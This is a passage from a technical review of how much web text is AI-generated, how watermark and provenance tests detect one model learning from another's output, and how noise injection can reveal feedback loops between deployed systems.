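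The team ran an open detector from the company Pangram on every page and Binoculars on every page with English text. To measure false alarms, they used the 30 crawls from before 2022 as controls, because AI text was then so rare online that nearly every flag must be a mistake. They had chosen the open detector's cutoff so that it would wrongly flag 1% of human texts in benchmark data, but it flagged 4.5% of the English-only control pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. The false alarms clustered by website, which suggests that page templates caused them. As a check, the team ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of the control pages. It flagged two, neither of which the open detector had flagged.

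No comparable sample of web pages known to be AI-written exists, so Visokay and colleagues had to estimate Pangram's sensitivity from benchmarks. They left out the test sets that came from the same source as Pangram's training data, which lowered the estimated sensitivity to fully AI-written English from about 0.90 to 0.73. Keeping those sets would have made the estimated share of AI-written pages about 20% too low.

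They then fitted a statistical model that jointly estimates the detectors' error rates and the share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text. The estimated share was 23.6% in August 2026, with a 95% credible interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The growth is very uneven. The share is 11.6% in the most central tier, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% in the least central tier, where most sites belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals. The two least central tiers together account for about 79% of the increase since December 2021. The share is 32.8% among English-only pages and 17.0% among pages with no English. Pages on .com domains are about five times as likely to contain AI text as .edu or .gov pages. A developer that collects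 mainly from well-linked sites or government pages will therefore get much less AI text than the average suggests.

The narrow interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Binoculars contributed little, so the estimate depends almost entirely on Pangram. The correction formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for a detector that flags pages at random. For Binoculars, this value was between −0.06 and 0.04 across different kinds of page in the control period. In the latest crawls, Binoculars flagged only 8–13% of the pages that Pangram flagged.

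The estimate also depends on how the detectors' error rates are assumed to change over time. When more pages trigger the detector, either AI text has spread or the detector has begun to flag more human text, and flag counts alone are not enough to tell which. Visokay and colleagues let the error rates change once, at the end of 2021, and hold them fixed afterwards. Other versions with one change gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2% if they let the share of AI pages vary over time. A version with no change in the error rates gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot that let the specificity drift gradually, the final share ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift the team allowed. The data could not distinguish this version from the one with a single change. A quarter is a reasonable central estimate, but the true share could be well below it.

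### Why Pew and Graphite report different shares

Two other recent measurements use Common Crawl but reach very different estimates. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July 2026. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which the marketing agency Graphite published in May 2026, puts the share of online articles written by AI at 50%.

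| Source | What it counts | Treatment of detector errors | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, all languages | Corrects for both kinds | 24% (33% for English only) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | Reports raw flags | 10% |
| Graphite | Newly published English articles | Averages three detectors | 50% |

The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages is surprising because both teams used the same open Pangram detector, a month apart. Correcting for detector errors with the formula closes little of the gap. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human pages, about the rate on Pew's pre-ChatGPT pages, and has a sensitivity of 0.73, then a flagged share of 10% implies a true share of 12.5%.

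The choice of text explains more of the difference. Pew ran the detector on the full body text of each page, while Visokay and colleagues first removed menus and other boilerplate, then dropped short pages. They estimate that without these steps their detector would flag 13–19% of English pages. That is still above 10%, and a difference in cutoffs may account for the rest. Pew chose its cutoff to match the results of Pangram's commercial model. This cutoff produced far fewer false alarms on old pages than Visokay and colleagues' cutoff, so it was probably stricter and missed more AI text.

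Graphite measures the AI-generated share of new articles rather than of everything already on the web. It selected 55,400 English articles dated between January 2020 and March 2026 and classed an article as AI-generated if most of its text was machine-written. The AI-generated share reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's launch and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Pew's closest equivalent is 35%, for pages dated after ChatGPT's launch. That group includes pages from early 2023, when AI text was still uncommon, and only 10–15% of pages carry a date.

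Graphite's plateau doesn't fit well with the acceleration in the October study. If half of new pages contain AI text and old pages disappear at a steady rate, the share across the whole web keeps rising towards 50%, but more and more slowly. Visokay and colleagues found that the rise is speeding up. Publishers may be putting AI text on pages that aren't articles, such as product listings, using it to rewrite old pages, or publishing faster. The detector may also be raising more false alarms than before, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real.

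Graphite's revised estimates show how much a headline can depend on the detector. Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, from October 2025, used a single detector with a false-positive rate of 4.2% and reported that AI articles had overtaken human ones in November 2024. The newer study replaces those results with estimates that are 3.3 points lower on average and put AI articles at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025, still short of half. The studies' agreement that AI text has grown quickly is convincing, but the three in the table are not fully independent, because each relies at least partly on Pangram. Their estimates are all far below an older Europol forecast, cited in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

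### When people write like models

Bestvater and colleagues counted words that language models use unusually often, such as "delve" and "tapestry", on pages published since ChatGPT's launch. These words rose from 12 per 10,000 in early 2023 to 26 in early 2026, and em dashes rose from about 6 to 11. Most of the increase is probably text from AI models, but human writing may also be changing, because people pick up phrases from what they read. The frequency of the words more than doubled by early 2024 and has changed little since, while em dashes became more common only from 2025. A detector that relied on the vocabulary of 2023 would therefore have shown AI text levelling off in early 2024.

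If people adopt a model's phrasing, the detector wrongly flags more human writing, so its specificity falls and the measured share of AI-generated material rises even if the true share doesn't. For example, if the true share stays at 10% and the sensitivity at 0.90 while the specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the flagged share rises from 13.5% to 18%. An investigator who still corrects with the old specificity will estimate the share at 15.3%, about half again as high as the true 10%.

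Control pages from before 2022 can't reveal this problem, because their writers had never read a chatbot's prose. Investigators would need new samples of writing known to be human. One of the benchmarks that Visokay and colleagues used contains 95 texts that recruited authors wrote without AI. Collecting a similar set every year, with many more writers and on the kinds of subject found on the web, would show whether the specificity was falling. It would also provide evidence about feedback loops, since writing that has absorbed a model's habits is no longer strictly a fresh data source.

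The detector's sensitivity can also fall when new models write differently from the models whose text it was trained on. This hides growth instead of exaggerating it, so the two kinds of drift can partly cancel out and leave a trend that looks smooth.

### Search results and chatbot citations

For loops that run through web search instead of retraining, the pages a search engine returns matter more than those in an archive. Graphite also examined search results and found that people had written 86% of the articles among top Google results and 82% of those that chatbots cited, according to Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online*.

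That leaves 14% and 18% for AI, far less than the half that Graphite finds among new articles. If Graphite used the same detector as in its 2025 study of articles, correcting for that detector's errors lowers the two shares to about 10% and 14.5%. The measurements are a year old and may be out of date, because the share of AI text on the web may be growing by eight points a year. There seems to be no newer measurement.

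Even when AI pages make up a small share of citations, many answers can include at least one. If each citation has a 14.5% chance of being an AI page, an answer with five independent citations has a 54% chance of including at least one. The share also differs between subjects, which an average doesn't show. A famous event has thousands of human-written sources, while an obscure product may have only three pages about it, and another assistant may have written all of them.

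Search engines may be limiting the spread of AI text. Graphite suspects that the AI-generated share of new articles stopped growing because publishers found that such articles rank poorly. If so, ranking acts as a self-correcting loop, and a change to a ranking algorithm could weaken that loop even if the language models stayed the same.

An investigator could monitor this channel at fairly low cost by asking several assistants the same few thousand questions every week and saving the dated answers and the pages they cite. A detector could then estimate the share of cited pages that are AI-generated. The dates would be even more useful, because they could show how a claim spreads. If an assistant invents a fact in week one, a new page repeats it in week three, and a second assistant cites that page in week four, the investigator has found a path from one assistant to another. If the first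 assistant later cites a page based on the second one's answer, that path has become a feedback loop.

### From exposure to influence

The share of AI text in an archive shows what a model could be trained on, but the text actually used depends on how the developer selects and weights the data, as Visokay and colleagues acknowledge. Filters can raise or lower the share of AI text in the training data. Suppose 24% of pages in a crawl contain AI text, and a developer deletes every page flagged by a detector that catches 73% of those pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of the others. Pages with AI text then make up about 8% of what remains. If the developer instead filters for polished writing, and pages with AI text pass twice as often as the others, their share rises to 39%.

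At Pangram's error rate on the control pages, deleting flagged pages would remove more than a quarter of human-written bilingual text. It would also leave behind the AI pages that the detector missed, so a developer who checked the cleaned data with the same detector would find no AI text. Only a different detector, or marks added by the companies that generated the pages, could reveal what remains.

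Detectors respond to style, but much of a feedback loop's effect depends on content. A detector may flag a scientist's article because a chatbot corrected the grammar, even though every finding in it is new. It will miss a page on which a person repeats, in their own words, something a chatbot made up. A count of flagged documents can therefore include new information while omitting errors that are passing from one model towards the next.

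Prevalence figures also don't show which model produced the text. An arrow in an interaction graph starts at a particular model, but an ordinary detector reports only that some model probably wrote the text. A developer who knows that 8% of its training data is synthetic still doesn't know whether the text came from one rival or fifty, or whether any of those models receives no natural data. Even a correct source label on every page would not show that training on those pages changed the developer's model. Showing that requires testing the model itself, for example for traces of a watermark.

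## Testing whether one model learned from another's output

In the training-data channel, an arrow from model A to model B means that A's text changed B's parameters. The best evidence for such an arrow is a trace in B that could only have come from A's text, such as one a watermark can leave.

### The radioactivity test

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a model trained on watermarked text becomes slightly more likely to produce the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the watermark favours. They call this trace radioactivity. To test whether model B learned from model A's watermarked output, A's developer needs the secret key, some watermarked text from A and a way to query B.

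The favoured, or green, tokens depend on the preceding text. In the main experiments, the key and the two preceding tokens determined which quarter of the vocabulary was green.

A's developer feeds watermarked text into B and records which token B predicts at each position. Ordinary prompts would work badly, because the green lists for different sequences are unrelated, so B can only have learned to prefer green tokens after sequences that occurred in the watermarked text it trained on. The test text can differ from that training text, but the two must share many short sequences.

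The developer then removes repeats. Each combination of preceding tokens and predicted token counts only once, and a position doesn't count if its preceding tokens already occurred in the text that B is reading. Otherwise B could score well by copying from that text. Sander and colleagues checked the test on models that had never trained on watermarked text. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if no trace exists, so a valid test should average 0.5 on such models. The average was below 10⁻³⁰ without the second rule and 0.42 with both rules.

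Suppose 10,000 predictions remain and the green share is 0.25. A model with no trace of the watermark should predict about 2,500 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 43.3. If B predicts 2,650, the count is 150 above the expected value, so z is about 3.5. A count that high would occur by chance about 3 times in 10,000.

B's preference in this example is tiny, at 26.5% instead of 25%, but more predictions make it easier to detect. At the same rate, 100,000 predictions would give a z of about 11. An investigator who tests many pairs of models needs this stronger evidence. Twenty developers have 380 possible arrows between them, so keeping the risk of even one false arrow below 5% requires a p-value below about 0.00013 for each test. The 2,650 green predictions would not meet that standard.

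The calculation also assumes that the green share is 25% in ordinary language. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues warn in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) that removing repeats may not guarantee this, because some phrases are much more common than others and a key can favour them by chance. If a key's true baseline were 26%, that difference would account for 100 of the 150 extra green predictions. Fernandez and colleagues therefore tried 50 keys on unmarked text, kept the one whose p-values behaved best for each setting, and checked the false-alarm rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

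### How much marked text is enough

Sander and colleagues had Llama-2-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers. They mixed watermarked and unwatermarked pairs in different proportions, then fine-tuned the older Llama-1 (trained it further) on these mixtures.

If A's developer had kept all the text that A produced for B's developer, the test gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ when marked text made up just 1% of the fine-tuning data, even with access only to B's written answers. Without those records, a p-value below 10⁻⁵ required about 5% marked text if A's developer could see B's token probabilities. If A's developer could see only written answers, it required about 10% marked text and roughly 10,000 queries.

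An investigator looking for an accidental loop will usually be in that last position, with no records and no access to B's probabilities. About 24% of web pages contain AI text, but many models wrote it, and much of it predates widespread marking. Even if one company's model had written a fifth of that text, all of it marked, the marked text would account for about 5% of pages. The experiments also covered fine-tuning, whereas developers use most crawled text in pretraining, the much larger first stage. The 2024 test is therefore better suited to detecting deliberate distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on a teacher's output, than accidental training on crawled text.

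The design of the watermark matters as much as the quantity of text. When every training text was marked and the testers scored 30,000 tokens of B's answers, the p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ for a watermark that used one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ for one that used two, and about 0.04 for one that used four, because longer sequences recur less often. A model fine-tuned on marked English text showed a very strong trace in English, but in the tested language where the trace was weakest, the p-value was about 0.01. Further fine-tuning on human text weakened the trace without removing it, and in one case the p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

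### Comparing the real key with decoys

Counting green tokens works less well when the teacher nearly always picks its most likely word, because the watermark then has few choices to influence. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this case that uses only the suspect's written answers. It relies on a third model, the probe, which has never trained on watermarked text.

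The tester computes a gradient for each piece of text: the suspect's answers, teacher text marked with the real key, and teacher text marked with many decoy keys that the teacher never used in public. A text's gradient is the direction in which changing the probe's parameters would make that text more likely. Most of each gradient reflects the task, such as solving maths problems, so the tester removes the 100 main directions that clean models have in common. If the suspect learned from the marked text, what remains of its gradients should line up better with the real-key gradients than with the decoy ones.

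The p-value is the real key's rank divided by the total number of keys. If the real key scores higher than all 999 decoys, p is 1/1,000. This figure is exact because the same random process generates all the keys, so without a link between the models, the real key is equally likely to take any rank. The comparison also accounts for the uneven baseline that Fernandez and colleagues describe, since the same quirks of language affect the decoys' scores.

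Chang and colleagues tested 1,200 student models of one DeepSeek teacher. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their test detected 79% of the students when the watermark used one preceding token, compared with 29% for the older test. With three preceding tokens, the rates were 45% and 1.3%. A negative result is still weak evidence against a link. If an investigator puts the probability of a link at 50%, and a test that detects 45% of links comes back negative, the probability is still about 35%. The result also applies only to the subject of the prompts, since a student might have learned maths from the teacher and poetry from another source.

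Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026. In principle, the company could use the watermark to test whether models trained since then learned from Claude's output, though whether this works would depend on the watermark's design.

### Marks that go into the model itself

*WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) describes a way to train a watermark into a model's parameters, to stop someone who steals the model from leaving the watermark out. The method is for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. It trains three of these subnetworks to favour a secret list of green tokens.

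In the distillation test, marked teachers continued 40,000 passages of web text, and a student from another model family, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on the continuations. The detector flagged 79.2% of the student's texts when the teacher was OLMoE and 81.1% when it was a DeepSeek model. When the teachers were unmarked, it flagged 1.4% and 1.3% of the students' texts, slightly above the intended 1%.

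Chang and colleagues' 79% is the share of models detected, each from many answers, while te Lintelo and colleagues' 79% is the share of single texts detected. Te Lintelo and colleagues' detector would flag about 80 of 100 texts from one student, compared with one or two of 100 from a control, so a judgement about a whole model could be much more certain than 79% suggests. Their test was easy in one respect, because the student's new training data consisted entirely of marked text, and a crawled dataset would contain far less.

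te Lintelo and colleagues list sampling watermarks as unable to survive distillation, which conflicts with the results of the other two teams. They may have in mind a thief who produces the training text with the stolen model, in which case the text never had a watermark to pass on.

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, keep the mark in the sampling step but design it for future student models to learn. An ordinary watermark gives every green token the same boost. Their method uses a stand-in for the unknown student and boosts each green token in proportion to the probability the stand-in assigns it, so a token at 0.2 gets 200 times the boost of one at 0.001. Boosting likely tokens damages the text less, and a student absorbs them more readily. With the teacher equally accurate on school maths problems, the p-value fell from 0.09 under the ordinary scheme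 to 0.01. That is still too weak to support an accusation on its own, partly because the paper uses a deliberately cautious formula, p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²), where n is the number of predictions, g the observed green share and γ the expected one. For the 2,650 green predictions above, this formula gives 0.011 instead of 0.0003.

A mark can pass to a student that never receives the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the students wrote their own answers and a marked evaluator returned only scores. Training on those scores transferred the mark to both the form of the students' answers and their problem-solving strategies. A search of the student's training documents for AI text would therefore miss this influence.

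### Tests that need no mark

Developers released many models before anyone marked their output. Some tests use traces that ordinary training leaves, though most of these tests check whether two models belong to the same family rather than whether one learned from the other's text.

Language models remember recent training examples slightly better than early ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether a suspect model derives from another model, A. The test measures how probable the suspect finds each of A's training examples, then correlates those probabilities with the order in which A saw the examples. If A's developer shuffled the data, an independent model should show no correlation. The real correlations are small, between 0.001 and 0.1, but can be detected reliably with thousands of examples.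 For more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The test also suggested that one version of Pythia, a model that researchers use to study training, had trained on a different dataset from the one named in its documentation. All these suspects had inherited A's parameters, so the experiments don't show that the test would work on a model that only read A's text.

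The test in *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the source model gets wrong in a consistent and unusual way, and checks whether the suspect model makes the same mistakes. The errors need to be unusual because unrelated models often share common ones. In one example, a related model matched 39 of the 40 answers and an unrelated one matched 10. Across 770 pairs of models, the test found 87.8% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. The related models included distilled students as well as fine-tuned and merged versions, so a match doesn't show how the two models came to be related. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the test's score as the only basis for an accusation.

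*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can identify several ancestors of a suspect model. It tests whether any candidate is significantly closer to the suspect than the rest, sets that candidate aside, and repeats until none stands out. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the method found both in 96% of cases and selected 2.1 models on average. The method provably limits the risk of missing an ancestor, but it can still select an unrelated model that resembles the suspect because the two trained on similar data.

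| Test | What the tester needs | Protection against false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Sander and colleagues | Key, marked text, suspect's probabilities or many answers | Exact p-value if the key has no bias |
| Chang and colleagues | Key, access to the teacher, suspect's answers | Exact p-value from the key's rank |
| te Lintelo and colleagues | Secret seed, marked and unmarked teacher, suspect's text | Measured threshold, no exact guarantee |
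| Xu and colleagues | Key, suspect's probabilities or answers | Cautious upper limit on the p-value |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | A's training data in order, suspect's probabilities or estimates of them | Exact p-value if A's developer shuffled the data |
| Zhang and colleagues | Source's token scores, suspect's answers | Measured rate, no guarantee |
| Qiu and colleagues | Answers from the suspect and every candidate | None for unrelated models that are unusually similar |

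### Why shared weights are the wrong evidence

One possible test is to compare the two models' parameters (weights), if both sets are public. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a method that removes the structure that training produces in every model of this type and compares what is left. On small test models, the method's score perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and compressed descendants from independent models.

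Distilled students scored near zero, as unrelated models did. That is correct for Thakur and Khoury's test, which checks whether two models share an ancestor in their weights. A student that starts from its own random weights can end up with similar behaviour but quite different weights, because many settings of a network produce nearly the same output. In a feedback loop between competitors, influence usually travels through text, so a weight test could find no relation between any pair in the loop. The score is also symmetric, so a high value shows that two models are related but not which came first or which influenced the other.

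### Traits in apparently unrelated data

Watermarks show that training can pass on a preference that no reader would notice in the text. Cloud and co-workers reported a stranger case in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes enthusiastically named the cat.

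Cloud and co-workers found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They did not observe it when teacher and student came from different base models. Schrodi and co-workers later reproduced the effect in a small Gemma model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check this explanation against the GPT results.

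If the explanation is right, subliminal learning matters less for pretraining on web text, where developers normally update all the parameters. Sander and colleagues found that watermark traces, by contrast, were much weaker after fine-tuning with a version of LoRA than after full fine-tuning, so doubts about subliminal learning don't apply to radioactivity.

Even within its limits, the result shows that content filters can fail. A developer who wants to keep a rival's bias out of a model might delete every document that expresses the bias, but in the cat experiment that filter would have deleted nothing. A filter based on origin would have worked, because it would have removed all the teacher's output regardless of subject. The risk is probably greatest between models built on the same open-weight base, or between successive versions from one company. Weight tests are useful here because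 they can identify these pairs, for which a content filter is least adequate.

### From one arrow to a round trip

A positive test for A's key in B shows only that B learned from A. To show a loop, someone must also find B's key in a later version of A. A's text must predate B's training, and B's text must predate the training of that later version. Even then, the tests show that a route from A to B and back exists, but not that anything travelled all of it. B may have learned facts from A, while A learned only a formatting style from B.

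An operator could look for a complete trip by giving each release its own watermark key and testing its next model for the keys of earlier ones. It has both the keys and the new model's weights, so it can run the most sensitive version of the test without a rival's permission. Recognising one's own output in order to filter it from training data is an old idea. Fernandez and colleagues cite a 2011 method that Google presumably used to keep its automatic translations out of future training data, and *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists preventing self-training among the uses of its watermark. Testing the next model would go further than filtering, and what follows is reasoning from the experiments above, not a report of results.

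The new model could carry an old key even if no influence passed through another agent. The company may have deliberately trained on its old model's output, or its crawler may have collected output that users posted online. To rule out these causes, the company would have to exclude its internal synthetic data before training and delete every crawled document in which it can detect the old key. It would also need to add the mark during sampling, because a mark in the weights would pass to any new model that started from them.

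A trace that survived all this would be only weak evidence of another model's influence, since short or edited pages escape the filter. For stronger evidence, the company could train two small models on the filtered data, one with B's pages included and the other with the same number of human-written pages in their place. If a trace of A's old key appeared only in the first model, B's text carried it. The company would need B's operator to identify B's pages, or at least to check candidate pages against B's key.

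This works only if the mark survives being passed from A to B and back. Suppose A's text is 40% green instead of 25%, and B ends up at 26.5%, so a tenth of the excess survives. If the next model also keeps a tenth, its green share is 25.15%. Detecting that with the same confidence takes a million predictions instead of 10,000, and a third pass would require 100 million. An operator could feasibly run a million predictions on its own model, but a bias of 0.15 percentage points in the key would then look exactly like a loop, so decoy keys would be essential.

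The assumption that a tenth survives is only an illustration, and some marks survive much better. In the test by te Lintelo and colleagues, the detector flagged about 80% of the students' texts, compared with 92% to 95% of the teachers' own, so those students could plausibly have passed the mark on. In *Asking Back* (2026), which places the mark in how a model interacts with users, one student model showed the marked behaviour in 32.0% of answers, while its teacher showed it in 17.8%. The behaviour therefore became 1.8 times as common in a single pass. If further passes around a loop also amplified it, it would keep growing until it levelled off. However, this result comes from one student family and one version of the mark, and it doesn't show that a second pass would have the same effect.

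Paraphrasing can also make a watermark harder to detect without removing errors. When another model paraphrased the texts in te Lintelo and colleagues' experiments, detection fell to between 35% and 57%, although the meaning largely survived. A false date would survive such a rewrite. A's next model could therefore still contain A's old mistake even if the old key is undetectable in it.

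## Detecting a loop by adding random noise to outputs

A watermark test works because the key is random and only the marked text depends on it. The same reasoning applies to agents that produce prices, scores or rankings. An operator adds a small random amount to each output, records the amounts, and checks whether its own later outputs depend on those amounts.

### Publishing a prediction plus noise

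*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) describes a search engine that learns to recognise news pages partly from how often people click on them. The engine features pages it classes as news, featured pages get more clicks, and the extra clicks raise its next prediction that the page is news. If engineers knew that featuring was the only route for feedback, they could stop featuring pages in some searches and compare the results. But in a large system where many classifiers feed one another, nobody can list every route in advance.

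Wager and colleagues define feedback as the difference between a model's prediction and the one it would have made if it had never published its earlier predictions. Comparing today's predictions with tomorrow's doesn't measure this, because the two would agree even without feedback when the input stays the same, as when a news page is still a news page the next day, which is usually the case. Engineers could try to measure feedback by switching the model off for a while, but other software may depend on it.

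They add noise instead. For each case, such as a web page, the operator computes the prediction ŷ(t), draws a random number ν(t), and publishes the sum. In the next round it regresses the new prediction on the old noise. If raising a published prediction by 1 raises the next one by β, the estimate of β is

β̂ = Cov(ŷ(t+1), ν(t)) / Var(ν(t))

The standard error of the estimated feedback is about σ / (σ_ν √n), where σ is the natural standard deviation of the next predictions, σ_ν is the standard deviation of the added noise, and n is the number of cases. With natural noise of 0.5, added noise of 0.1 and 100,000 cases, the standard error is about 0.016. A feedback of 0.05 would be about three standard errors from zero, but a feedback of 0.01 would go undetected. Halving the added noise doubles the standard error, and the operator would need four times as many cases to make up for it.

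The operator can make the estimate more precise by first subtracting from tomorrow's prediction the part that today's prediction explains. If today's predictions explain three quarters of the variance in tomorrow's, this halves the standard error to about 0.008.

Feedback is often nonlinear, so the full method replaces β with a curve that can bend and jump. The noise shows how the next prediction changes when the published one moves slightly, and the fit joins these local changes into one curve. The fit can't recover a constant, so if publishing raised every later prediction by the same amount, the method would miss it. Small noise also reveals only how systems react to small changes. If a rival's program ignores price changes below 5%, noise of 1% will produce no reaction, although a real error of 20% might.

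### A pilot with simulated feedback

In their pilot study, Wager and colleagues inserted simulated feedback into a search engine's historical logs and tested whether the method could find it, rather than looking for real feedback in a live system. The engine's operators were about to connect the classifier more closely to other predictive systems, and the researchers wanted an early warning if this created harmful loops.

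The logs held about 100,000 records. The researchers fit the classifier on half of them and used the other half to simulate five time periods, with added noise of 0.1 in each. About six rules generated the feedback. A typical rule raised a feature of a page by a random amount if that feature was already high and the last published prediction was above zero. Such rules violate the method's assumption that feedback depends only on the published prediction. Even so, the estimated curve had roughly the right shape, including a jump at zero that the researchers had reason to expect and had allowed for.

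The method recovered six curves, including one with no feedback, in separate simulations with 100,000 cases, natural noise of 0.5 and added noise of 0.25. The statistics therefore seem sound, but these experiments can't show how common or strong feedback is in systems that people use.

Noise also makes the published predictions less accurate. Under Wager and colleagues' formulas, ignoring a feedback of β adds β² times the mean squared prediction to the squared error, while measuring and correcting it adds the noise variance σ_ν² plus a small estimation error. Suppose the mean squared prediction is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so that it adds about 0.01. Using the noise to correct a feedback of 0.2 improves accuracy, because ignoring that feedback would add 0.04. Ignoring a feedback of 0.05 would add only 0.0025, less than the noise does. But this comparison counts only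 one model's accuracy, and an operator worried about a loop that could amplify errors has more reason to accept the noise.

### The trip through another agent

Wager and colleagues measure a model's effect on its own next prediction, regardless of the path that effect takes. The extension to several agents below is derived from the two-agent matrix, in which each agent keeps 0.5 of its own deviation and picks up 0.6 of the other's. No experiment has tested this extension.

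Agent 1's operator adds random noise to its output and measures how strongly the agent's later outputs depend on that noise. After one round the slope is 0.5, which is agent 1's effect on itself. If this were the only effect, the slope after two rounds would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the measured slope is 0.61. The excess of 0.36 comes from the effect that passed to agent 2 and back, with a slope of 0.6 in each direction (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36). If each measured slope has a standard error of 0.016 and the errors are independent, the excess is about 16 standard errors from zero.

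A third round would tell the operator whether the loop amplifies disturbances. Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the slopes after one, two and three rounds, here 0.5, 0.61 and 0.665. If there is exactly one other agent and all effects are linear, then

strength of the round trip = r₂ − r₁² = 0.36

agent 2's effect on itself = (r₃ + r₁³ − 2r₁r₂) / (r₂ − r₁²) = 0.5

These two numbers and r₁ determine the largest eigenvalue, 1.1. Its standard error is about 0.03 if the errors in the three slopes are independent. The operator of agent 1 could then conclude, without any data from agent 2's operator, that disturbances grow by about 10% a round.

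The excess could also be a delayed effect of agent 1 on itself. For example, some customers may take two rounds to react to a price, and their reaction then changes agent 1's next output. Suppose agent 1 has no partner but keeps 0.5 of its deviation from one round ago, 0.36 from two rounds ago, 0.18 from three, and so on, halving with each earlier round. Its slopes would match those in the two-agent loop in every round, so no amount of data on agent 1's noise and outputs could separate the two explanations.

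The operators can distinguish a loop from agent 1 reacting to itself with a delay if each adds its own independent noise. They then regress agent 2's next output on agent 1's noise, and agent 1's next output on agent 2's noise. In the loop, both slopes are 0.6 and their product matches the excess of 0.36. If agent 1 is only reacting to itself with a delay, at least one of the slopes is zero. If the excess were 0.50 and the product still 0.36, the remaining 0.14 would have to come from some other route, such as a delayed effect or a third agent. The operators wouldn't have to show each other their models, because each could hand over its past noise values and receive one slope in return.

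One operator can sometimes do this alone if the rival's outputs are public and the operator knows its own program. In the fly book case, suppose profnath's owner had cut a price of $100 to $90 for one day. If bordeebook's price had continued on its old path, profnath's next price would have been $126.84. But bordeebook's program would have copied the cut, so profnath's next price would have been $114.16. One cut would have been enough to reveal the loop because neither pricing rule contained any randomness.

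### When independent noise cancels out

The small standard error of 0.016 depends on perturbing 100,000 cases separately. This works if the feedback returns to the same case, as when clicks on a page change the next prediction for that page. Many loops between agents don't work like this. A rival may respond to the average of a shop's 100,000 prices, where independent noise almost cancels out. Noise of 0.1 per price moves the average by only about 0.0003, so the rival barely reacts. Any reaction affects all the prices alike, so a regression that compares one price with another would detect no feedback.

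To find such a loop, the operator has to move all its prices together, with one random draw per round, so the sample size is the number of rounds. With the same noise levels, a year of hourly rounds gives a standard error of about 0.05, while a year of weekly rounds gives about 0.7, which is too large to be useful. If rivals respond separately in each region or product group, the operator can compromise by making one draw for each.

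### Switching predictions on a schedule

CheckerBoard detection instead looks for feedback in the mix of cases that reach a model. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) call a change in this mix "performative drift" if the model's predictions caused it. For example, if a bank approves one type of application, more people may submit similar ones.

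CheckerBoard replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. It splits the range of one feature, such as income, into groups and assigns each group a prediction of 0 or 1. After a set number of cases, called the trial length, it swaps the predictions, so a group that had been getting 1 now gets 0. For each trial and each class, it calculates how much the density of cases changed between the first and last stretches of the trial. A Mann–Whitney test then checks whether the changes for correctly predicted cases differ from those for incorrectly predicted ones. An outside trend is unlikely to reverse every time the pattern does, so a difference suggests that the predictions caused the changes.

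Gower-Winter and colleagues tested this on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, usually with a trial length of 1,000 and 50 repetitions per setting. The algorithm detected performative drift more often in longer trials, because the feedback had more time to build up. When there was no performative drift, it raised false alarms in between 0% and 20% of runs. They call this rate low, but it can be far above the 1% significance level they set, so an investigator should want more than one positive result. In an experiment where predictions made similar cases rarer, the algorithm reported drift in 4% of runs with the weakest drift and 10% of runs with none.

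ADWIN, a standard drift detector, monitors incoming data. When paired with a model that caused drift, it outperformed CheckerBoard at all but the weakest drift, but it can't identify what caused the change. DDM, another standard detector, monitors a model's error rate. It detected no drift because the drift had not made the model less accurate.

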